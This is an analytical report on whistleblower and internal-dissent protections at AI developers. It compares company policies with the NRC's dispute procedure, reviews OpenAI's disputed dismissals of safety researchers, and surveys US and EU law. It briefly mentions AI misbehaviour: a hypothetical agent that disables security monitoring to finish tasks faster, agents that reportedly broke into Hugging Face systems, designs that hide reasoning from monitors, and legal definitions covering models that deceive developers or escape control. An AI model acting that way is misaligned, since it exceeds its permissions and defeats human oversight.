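AIWI examined OpenAI's policy more closely, comparing the 2024 text with the European Union's whistleblowing directive and the best-practice principles of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. Legal scholars, lawyers and a former Apple whistleblower contributed to the review. In a preliminary check of the 2026 version, AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI still could not tell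 how independent Compliance was from executives. It also found no way for an employee who disagrees with an outcome to appeal or go directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

Both exercises assess what companies have written or claimed. AIWI instead interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading developers, and found that many did not know about or understand their company's system. In a separate anonymous survey, one insider expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure. AIWI gives no sample size, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblower group. The findings are therefore better evidence that such fears exist than of how common they are.

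### Receiving a concern and reviewing a decision

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted a duty to receive certain reports, but neither gives staff a full right to contest a decision. Such a right would require the company to have someone other than the decision-maker review the decision and then to answer the employee.

OpenAI comes closer, because Compliance is separate from the team that makes a launch decision. But Compliance checks how the company reached the decision, not whether it is sound, and doesn't have to tell the employee the reasons for the decision. OpenAI asks staff who dislike an outcome to consider whether it rested on good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it did, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is fair, but an employee can hardly judge the reasoning without seeing it.

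### The nuclear regulator's procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear reactors, has long had a procedure for this kind of dispute. According to a history of the agency's safety culture by the NRC, it dates from about 1976 and was apparently a response to staff who had raised technical concerns in public. An employee can file a Differing Professional Opinion against an established agency position, while a separate "non-concurrence" process covers drafts. A directive from the NRC (2023) lays out the steps:

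1. The employee normally discusses the issue with management first. If that fails, she files a written objection that explains the disagreement, the possible consequences and the alternatives.
2. A program manager screens the objection and may try to arrange a quick settlement. An issue that the agency has already considered does not qualify without significant new information.
3. The agency sets up a panel, normally of three people, including one from a list that the employee can supply. Members should have no authority over her and, as far as possible, no part in the original decision.
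4. The panel agrees with the employee on a summary of the issues, studies the records, interviews people and writes a report.
5. A senior official makes the decision and gives the employee written reasons. The panel's recommendations do not bind the official.
6. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, in some offices, to the commissioners themselves. There is no further appeal.

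The procedure gives the employee no right to refuse assigned work. She cannot file anonymously, but a manager can file for her and keep her name confidential. When the case closes, the agency posts the file on an internal website and may release it to the public if she asks.

Staff rarely use the procedure. The NRC (2014) counted 28 filings since 2004, of which 24 had led to decisions and one had been withdrawn. The agency concluded that the process was sound and that most employees would be willing to use it. But the count does not show how often an objection changed the agency's position, which would be the best test of whether the panels make a difference.

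The NRC's own Office of the Inspector General has been less positive. Its 2000 *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* found that long-standing weaknesses still made the program less effective. In 2016, the office reported that employees worried about negative consequences if they used the program.

Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, published figures from an internal study he obtained for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In a 2015 staff survey, only 68 percent said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. A fifth had heard of someone receiving a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. The study identified about five possible reports of reprisal over three years. The survey covered the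 whole workforce, so it measures the general climate better than the experience of the few people who filed.

Cases also took a long time. Under the 2023 rules, the agency aimed to decide within 135 business days and to settle an appeal within another 77, or about ten months in total. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) that the agency had been "pretty slow" and that many of the disputes mattered little for safety. In March 2026 the agency cut its target for a decision to between 11 and 21 business days. It now ranks disputes by their importance for safety and lets the staff handling them set aside other work.

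Former NRC commissioners, managers and staff had called for similar changes at a 2025 workshop. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports that they considered the procedure critical to the agency's safety culture but wanted faster decisions and more ways to settle disputes early. The workshop's host, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, wants the agency to license new reactors faster. The new timetable may be too tight for hard cases, since the 2023 rules gave the panel alone 75 business days. The agency's two trials averaged 7.5 business days, but both concerned drafts rather than established positions.

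### An engineer who objects to a lawful release

In a hypothetical example, a company plans to release an AI agent that manages customers' computer networks. In three of 200 tests, the agent switched off security monitoring because it was slowing down a task. Management has seen the result and decided that warning customers is enough. No law or company rule forbids the release. The engineer who ran the tests expects customers to ignore the warning and attackers to exploit the lapses in monitoring.

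At OpenAI, she could take her concern to Compliance, which would check whether the right people had decided with enough information. They had, so Compliance could close the matter and tell her the review was over. It could also pass her concern to the Safety and Security Committee, but she could not insist on this. Her position would be much stronger if management had never seen the test results, because Compliance looks for that kind of failure.

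At Anthropic, the channel for breaches would not help her, because nobody has breached the scaling policy. She could criticise the next risk report if it covered the agent, and her criticism would reach the board and the trust, perhaps months after the release. The one exception to this order is that the board and the trust would have to approve the risk report themselves if Anthropic justified going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from competitors' systems.

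The policy xAI described in 2025 covered only violations of the law, so it gave employees no channel for raising safety concerns about lawful conduct. Google DeepMind reported that its policy covers credible concerns of this kind, but outsiders cannot check what happens to them.

The table compares the two published channels with the nuclear procedure.

| | OpenAI, safety concern | Anthropic, report of a breach | NRC, 2023 rules |
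|---|---|---|---|
| Covers her objection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who examines it | Compliance, with specialists | Scaling officer or another executive | A panel, normally of three |
| What they examine | Whether the right people decided with enough information | Whether anyone breached the scaling policy | Whether the decision was right |
| What can follow | Closure, or referral to leaders or the board's committee | Correction of the breach and reports to the board | A decision with written reasons, then an appeal |
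| Anonymous filing | Yes | Yes | No, but a manager can file for her |

Under a version of the nuclear procedure, three people from outside the project, one of whom she could propose, would examine her tests and the planned warning. An executive could still approve the release afterward, but would have to explain why in writing. If the agent later exposed a customer to an attack, the company would have a record of who had rejected her objection and why.

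The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's appeal process would need some adjustment to work at OpenAI. Its appeals normally go to the top staff official, whose equivalent at a company is the chief executive. OpenAI's chief executive is also responsible for the original release decision, so an appeal there would have to go to the board's safety committee to reach anyone independent.

### Objections to a right to contest

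Delay is the most obvious drawback. A review of 135 business days takes more than six months, and a leading developer may release another major model in that time. The NRC's new targets would shorten the review to about a month at most, and a company could release a product while the panel worked. Releasing a model during the review is reasonable if it runs on the company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it if the engineer turns out to be right. But if the company publishes the model's weights, it can never recall the copies, so an early release is not reasonable. A right to contest would therefore have to put some releases on hold, and the company would need to decide beforehand which ones.

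Employees could also misuse the right, for example by stalling a rival team's project, reopening an argument they had lost, or filing dozens of objections as a group in protest. The NRC limits this by requiring informal discussion first and rejecting repeats, and it now spends less time on minor issues. It tells panels to ignore an objector's motives, which makes sense because someone with a grudge can still be right about a test. King put the number of formal disputes, including those over drafts, at about ten a year or fewer, compared with thousands of agency decisions. AI researchers may dispute decisions more often than nuclear inspectors do, but a company could try the procedure on a few kinds of decision first.

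Transformer accepts that executives have reason to fear becoming unable to manage their companies, or giving staff licence to release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. These fears are a better argument against protecting leaks than against an internal review, which keeps the information among people who already work for the company. An engineer whose concern gets a serious answer from the company also has less reason to take it elsewhere.

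A review could also blur responsibility. If a panel supports a release that goes wrong, the executive can blame the panel, and product teams may take less care if they expect an objector to catch their mistakes. The NRC partly addresses this by giving the panel only an advisory role, so one official has to make the decision and explain it. A favourable panel report still gives that official a partial defence if the decision turns out badly. But responsibility is no clearer under the current arrangements, where an executive may not have to explain the decision to the objector at all.

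The procedure might also change very little. A manager who has already decided can write a few paragraphs of reasons and carry on, and an employee who expects this may not bother to file. Fear is another obstacle. Many NRC staff were afraid to speak up even though they have civil-service protections that employees of AI developers lack. An engineer who can be fired at will and would forfeit unvested shares has more to lose by signing an objection. OpenAI and Anthropic already accept anonymous reports, and a company that adopted the nuclear procedure could keep that option by letting the panel question objectors through the software used for those reports.

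## Dismissals, confidentiality and the problem of proving retaliation

An employee who signs an objection has to trust that the company will not punish her for it. Dismissal is the most visible form of retaliation. A manager can also withhold a promotion, move a critic to a minor project or stop inviting her to meetings, and each of these could have an innocent explanation.

To prove retaliation, an employee has to show that the company would have treated her differently if she had kept quiet. The company holds most of the evidence, including managers' messages, investigators' notes and records of how it treated other people who broke the same rule. A dismissed employee usually loses access to her work email the same day.

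Secrecy is a further problem in safety work. A researcher may be unable to explain in public what she warned about because it involves an unreleased model, and the company can decline to explain what it says she did wrong for the same reason.

A company can also use a real breach of its rules as a pretext, a stated reason that hides the true one. Suppose the engineer who tested the network agent had broken company rules by emailing her results to a friend at a university to check her statistics. If ten colleagues had done the same and kept their jobs, dismissing her for it could still be retaliation. But her criticism of the release would not excuse a serious breach, such as sending the model's design to a competitor, for which the company would have dismissed her anyway.

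### The inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang at the start of October 2026. All three worked on safety and had argued for preserving people's ability to read a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A person or another program can sometimes catch misbehaviour by reading it. Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni also worked on. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

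The fullest account of what happened is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Over the summer, staff at AI companies discussed new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni shared it in an internal channel with about two dozen colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

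By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised the two to talk.

On September 1, The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told its staff that it was investigating the leak.

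Security investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They found that some of the three had set those messages to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to October 1, the day the Journal broke the story.

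### Allegations and answers

In its first statement, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI accused three unnamed people of breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". The company later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It told National Public Radio that each of the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI has not published a list of the violations, so the specific allegations come mainly from the researchers and press reports.

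| Allegation | The researchers' answer | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking to The Information | All three deny it and say the article undermined their own work | Has not publicly named them as the source |
| Improper contact with METR or Greenblatt | Korbak says talking to METR was his job, under policies OpenAI was still developing. Balesni says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | The violations went beyond this contact |
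| Disappearing messages on Signal | Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
| Opening an executive's email | Wang says she had access for recruiting, asked the IT staff to remove it, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |
| Sharing a board-level memo, according to rumours | They say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them and that it rests on a mistaken assumption | No known comment |

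Wang's case should be the easiest to settle. Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening the executive's email. If the company did not object to the access, it must have objected to what she opened or what she did with it. Email logs might show whether she opened one sensitive message or many, but OpenAI controls those logs.

Korbak's case is harder to judge. He wrote on October 8 that OpenAI had objected, without giving details, to how he communicated with METR. He later told the Journal that the company had complained of "unsanctioned channels", and he and Balesni said its leaders had cited the disappearing messages. These accounts may describe the same conversation in different detail. If the researchers' messages to Greenblatt are gone, OpenAI cannot read them and the researchers cannot produce them to show that they were harmless.

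Neither side disputes that the dismissals followed a leak inquiry or that the three had raised safety concerns. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers mishandled information and whether their advocacy contributed to the dismissals. The public does not know which documents were at issue, who received them, or whether the investigators found The Information's source. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies that he leaked anything confidential to the outlet.

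A third possibility is that OpenAI made an honest mistake. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as partly wishing the cause was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

### The letter to the overseers

Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to keep safety staff free to talk with outside experts. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back or for a review of the dismissals.

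A research leader responded in a memo to staff on October 7, strongly agreeing with the recommendations. The researchers published the letter the next day, and on October 9 OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. They wrote that the inquiry had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said that a back-and-forth would not be productive.

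None of the three bodies appears to have replied publicly. The Safety and Security Committee's proceedings are confidential, so it may have asked for the investigation file privately. The researchers had appealed to the company's overseers, but the only reply outsiders have seen came from the managers who made the disputed decision.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, then sent Altman 11 sets of questions about the case on October 29, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They wanted answers by November 13, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

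The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

### OpenAI's reasons for secrecy

OpenAI had good reason to take a leak about model design seriously. A competitor that learns how a new model works may save months of experiments. Even Anthropic keeps its model architectures from METR because it considers the risk of a leak too high. Secrecy can also serve safety, since a technique that makes models stronger and harder to monitor could spread to less careful developers. Spying is another concern. The Free Press Journal noted that authorities had arrested a Saudi national a few weeks before the dismissals on suspicion of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI.

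No company can let each employee decide which secrets are safe to share. A well-meaning researcher may remove everything that looks sensitive from a document and still do damage, because a remaining detail can reveal a secret to someone who has seen other documents.

Any sensible leak inquiry would also have looked at these three people, because they knew about the designs in question, held strong views on them, and talked to outside experts as part of their work. Investigators could have suspected them for those reasons without being hostile to safety research.

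OpenAI's public silence is defensible too. A precise account of the breach might reveal the secret or lead to a defamation suit. Even thezvi, who is generally critical of the company, accepts that there could be legal, ethical and practical obstacles to explaining a justified dismissal.

But these reasons do not explain why OpenAI would withhold a written explanation from the researchers themselves, who already know the secrets they worked with. Secrecy also would not prevent an independent director from reading the file.

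### Earlier disputes at Google and OpenAI

Timnit Gebru co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, and Google managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and wrote that if they did not tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. She also criticised the company's diversity efforts in an email to an internal group.

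That December, Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and said parts of her email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru replied that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and that she and her co-authors had allowed only a day for an internal review that normally took two weeks. Members of her team answered that Google often approved papers at such short notice. If they were right, Google enforced a rule against her that it often did not enforce against others.

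Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until April 2024, when The Information reported that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for leaking. In Aschenbrenner's version, given in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign after it dismissed Altman. He later wrote a memo about what he saw as poor security at OpenAI and, after a serious security incident, shared it with the board. By his account, the company reprimanded him and later dismissed him over a document he had sent to outside researchers.

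Aschenbrenner says that the document was harmless brainstorming, that sharing it was normal at OpenAI, and that the company told him he would have kept his job if he had not written the memo. If the company did tell him that, it came close to admitting retaliation, but the public has only his word for it. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

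In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned adult-content feature in ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) emphasise that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections, but concede that hardly anyone could prove it was retaliation. They are not neutral, since their article argues for stronger legal protection and Koch founded AIWI. A discrimination complaint also deserves an investigation, whatever the accused person thinks of a product.

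### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's old exit agreements are better documented than any of these dismissals because journalists obtained the contracts. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and forbade them to reveal that the promise existed.

Other company documents let OpenAI cancel vested equity, which employees had already earned, if they refused to sign. The company could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales where they could turn their equity into cash. OpenAI shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so equity excluded from these sales might be worth little in practice.

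Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement, which put nearly $2 million at risk. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he had quit after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. His refusal helped expose the arrangement, because former colleagues who had signed could not explain why they were silent.

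After the Vox report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so, and that the provision embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained the provision. He may have signed them without reading every clause, but OpenAI's leadership had approved the power to cancel equity. Later that month, the company told former employees that it was releasing them from their promise not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual. According to CapEdge, Altman later posted that OpenAI had removed both the non-disparagement clauses and the power to cancel vested equity.

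OpenAI may never have used its power to cancel equity, but an employee with $2 million at stake might keep quiet to be safe. An outside observer could not have detected that silence by counting cancellations.

AIWI traces the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 to discussions that Kokotajlo's public statement had prompted. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, some of them anonymously. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They asked companies to accept four principles:

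1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. Create a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, and let staff raise such concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
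4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI met much of the first request when it withdrew its exit terms. The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide when the other channels had failed, and nobody can take back a secret once it is published. The signatories addressed this by accepting that staff should not release confidential information needlessly and offering to use an anonymous process first if a company created an adequate one.

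The letter also drew attention in Washington, where five senators asked Altman that July about safety and the treatment of staff. In questions published by Senator Schatz's office, they pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and asked whether it followed the same practices itself.

### Four tests for an outsider

Outsiders cannot know what a manager was thinking, but they can check when the dismissal happened, how the employer treated comparable breaches, what reasons it gave in writing and whether anyone independent reviewed the decision. Courts look at similar evidence under formal rules on who has to prove what.

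Timing is the easiest evidence of retaliation to check, but also the least informative. The 2026 dismissals came about a month after METR's public report on the Hugging Face attack and 19 days after Altman promised evaluators employee-like access. They also came a month after the article that started the leak inquiry, so the inquiry explains the date as well as retaliation does. Researchers who constantly raise concerns, as Korbak had for months, will have raised one shortly before any dismissal, whatever its cause.

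Comparing the three dismissed employees with their colleagues would reveal much more about whether OpenAI retaliated. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition for a slower pace of AI development, and OpenAI is not known to have dismissed the others for signing it, so signing alone was probably not enough to get anyone dismissed. But the three were far more active than most signatories, so the best comparison would be with people who broke the same information rules but had not criticised the company. It would help to know whether any of the other employees questioned by OpenAI's investigators had also used disappearing messages with outsiders, and whether they kept their jobs.

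OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, so it presumably concluded that these breaches were deliberate or too serious to forgive. Without the comparison, outsiders cannot judge whether that conclusion was right. The unclear rules add to the problem. If safety staff had to improvise ways of working with METR, many may have broken a rule, and management could choose whom to punish.

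Written reasons for a dismissal commit a company to one explanation, which the employee can then answer. The three researchers say they never received a written account of what they had mishandled. OpenAI has publicly described the issue first as mishandled information, then as a pattern of misconduct, and then as a wider breach of trust. These descriptions are consistent with one another, but so general that almost no fact could contradict them. OpenAI has said that it generally keeps employment matters private, but this is a weak reason for withholding details from the employees themselves. According to KJZZ, Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three directly. OpenAI's lawyers may have advised against creating a document that the researchers could use in court.

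OpenAI has commissioned an independent review of a dismissal before. After the board removed Altman in 2023 and then took him back, it hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 the firm found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". However, The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. There is no public sign of an outside review for Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

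A retired judge could read the investigation file under a confidentiality agreement and interview both sides. To protect the model designs, the judge could then publish only findings on whether the evidence supported the stated reasons for dismissal and whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches alike.

The evidence so far does not show whether OpenAI retaliated. According to thezvi, most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of the company's record. That record deserves some weight, especially the exit agreements, which OpenAI kept hidden until journalists exposed them. But the Aschenbrenner and adult-content cases are also unresolved, so they cannot prove retaliation in this one. The press is also much more likely to cover the dismissal of a well-known safety advocate than that of an engineer who leaked product plans. OpenAI could settle much of this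 by sharing its file with someone independent, and its failure to do so counts somewhat against it.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

Korbak and colleagues argue that their dismissals made former coworkers afraid to speak. This could be true even if the dismissals were justified, because staff who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe and may avoid them all.

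There is little direct evidence that employees are afraid to speak up. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues had described being afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. His account may well be accurate, but he has an interest in the claim, and people who contact a fired colleague are probably more worried than average. Wang said she feared that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on, but that was a prediction. Current staff had said nothing publicly about the case when thezvi wrote about it. They may have been afraid, but they may also have trusted the company or followed a lawyer's advice.

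OpenAI staff had some freedom to speak openly before the dismissals, and the dismissals could reduce it. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written, as an OpenAI employee, that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans.

In a public post in October 2025, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the company's alleged intimidation of a small nonprofit. He began by saying that this was "possibly a risk to my whole career", as Fortune (2025) reported. His post supports the view both that OpenAI tolerated criticism and that its staff considered criticism dangerous.

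Employees may also keep quiet because they expect nothing to change. The House Democrats, citing The New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the two employees were willing to speak up, and better protection from dismissal would not have made the executives heed their warning.

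OpenAI could measure the effect better than anyone else. Its Compliance team knows how many safety concerns it received each month before and after October, and how many were anonymous. A fall in reports would support the researchers' claim, though a public scandal might prompt people to report more. A rise in the anonymous share would be easier to interpret, because it would suggest staff still had concerns but no longer wanted to give their names.

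## What the law protects

In most American states, whistleblower law probably would not protect the engineer who objects to the network agent, because these laws mainly cover people who report illegal conduct. An agent that switches off a customer's security monitoring in three of 200 tests may be dangerous, but no law forbids selling it.

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali and colleagues note that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, who can report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody has broken a rule. Congress has protected private-sector workers one industry at a time, including nuclear workers in 1978 and airline staff later, as Princeton CITP recounts in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. It has passed no such law for AI. An engineer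 who tested the agent for a federal agency would therefore have better protection than one who tested it for the company selling it.

### California's SB 53

California has gone furthest in filling this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. It also protects some of their staff, under a part of the act in the state's Labor Code. The details below come from the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

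The staff provisions apply to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model escaping control and killing or injuring someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An engineer who tests models for such behaviour clearly qualifies, but a data-centre technician who happens to notice somebody copying a model's weights may not.

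A covered employee can report two kinds of problem. The first is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". The risk must be foreseeable and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

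This is a high threshold. Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned in June 2026 that the company's agents might break into another firm's systems, as they did at Hugging Face in July. The warning would have described the kind of event the definition covers, because the agents were acting largely on their own. But it would have met the definition only if the employee had reason to expect far greater damage.

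The other reportable problem is a violation of the transparency law. A large developer violates this law if it breaks its own safety framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Skipping a test that the framework requires can therefore be illegal in California, and a covered employee can report it without showing that anyone was in danger.

An employee needs reasonable cause for her belief, but she is still protected if she turns out to be wrong. SB 53 covers disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. It would not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR as such, although it might have protected warnings he gave to his own managers.

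### The internal channel

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees a way to report information anonymously inside the company if they believe in good faith that it shows one of these dangers or violations. The company must then update the employee every month on its investigation and response.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This requirement partly makes up for the lack of regular board reports in OpenAI's own policy. An employee can also go to the attorney general without trying the internal channel first.

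From January 2027, the attorney general will publish an annual report with anonymised information about the disclosures the office has reviewed. The disclosures are exempt from public records requests. The annual reports could give outsiders their first regular information on how often AI staff report concerns to a regulator, though not on how many concerns stay inside the companies.

### Who has to prove what

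In a typical American employment case, the employer gives a reason for the dismissal and the employee has to show that it was a pretext. SB 53 moves much of that work to the employer, in two steps:

1. The employee shows that her protected report was a contributing factor in what happened to her. She has to prove this by a "preponderance of the evidence", which means that it is more likely than not.
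2. The company then has to prove that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had reported nothing. It has to do so by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard.

Suppose the company says it dismissed the engineer for emailing test results to a friend. If she shows that her report also played a part, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her for the email alone. Its records of how it treated colleagues who sent similar emails then matter, and it may lose if it cannot or will not produce them, whereas under the usual rules missing records would mostly hurt the employee.

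She still has to get past the first step, which can be hard when managers have put nothing incriminating in writing. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Murray v. UBS Securities* may help. The justices decided unanimously that a whistleblower suing under a financial law with the same two-step structure does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. California courts do not have to read SB 53 the same way, but its wording is very close to that law's.

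Lawsuits can take years, but under SB 53 a judge can order temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. In deciding whether to order it, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other staff. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still discipline the employee for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim.

### Criticism of the narrow coverage

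Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited the law for its secure channel and for making companies remind staff of their rights, but thought it fell short overall. SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

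SB 53 partly addresses this criticism by leaving in place California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a supervisor. The data-centre technician could therefore report a breach of the company's safety framework even if she is not a covered employee. But she would still lack protection for warning about a danger when the company has broken no law, which was the gap AI staff had originally complained about.

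### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and has no staff protections like California's. New York staff rely on Section 740 of the state's labour law, which covers every industry. Since 2022 it has protected people who report, object to or refuse to take part in an activity that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also protects former employees and individual contractors, and does not require the danger to meet a threshold of 50 casualties.

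The engineer would be much better protected in New York if she could describe a danger to public health or safety. A risk to hospital networks would probably qualify, but lost sales data might not. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to the authorities, except in cases such as imminent danger.

Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states that otherwise protect only reports of illegality. A 2024 amendment to the Illinois Whistleblower Act, in force since January 2025, also covers good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. For staff in both states, a frontier safety law helps mainly by giving developers more legal duties, because the general whistleblower law then protects people who report a breach of them. But OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco,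 so many of their safety staff depend on California's narrower rules.

### Europe

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and since August 2, 2026, it has covered reports of AI Act breaches. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues who help them, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true.

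The EU's whistleblower directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A worker may also go directly to the authorities, and the Commission's AI Office has run an online channel for insiders since November 2025. Unlike California's SB 53, the directive can also protect someone who goes public. That person must normally have reported to the authorities first and seen no appropriate action, but can skip that step if, for example, the public faces an imminent danger.

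The burden of proof also favours the employee more than it does in California. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal or demotion, the court presumes that the employer retaliated, and the employer has to prove that it had proper grounds.

The directive still covers only reports of suspected breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks (large-scale harms to public health, safety or society). A dangerous release could therefore be a breach in itself, though the same release might be legal in the United States. Details vary because each member state has written the directive into its own law. An engineer employed in San Francisco probably cannot rely on the directive.

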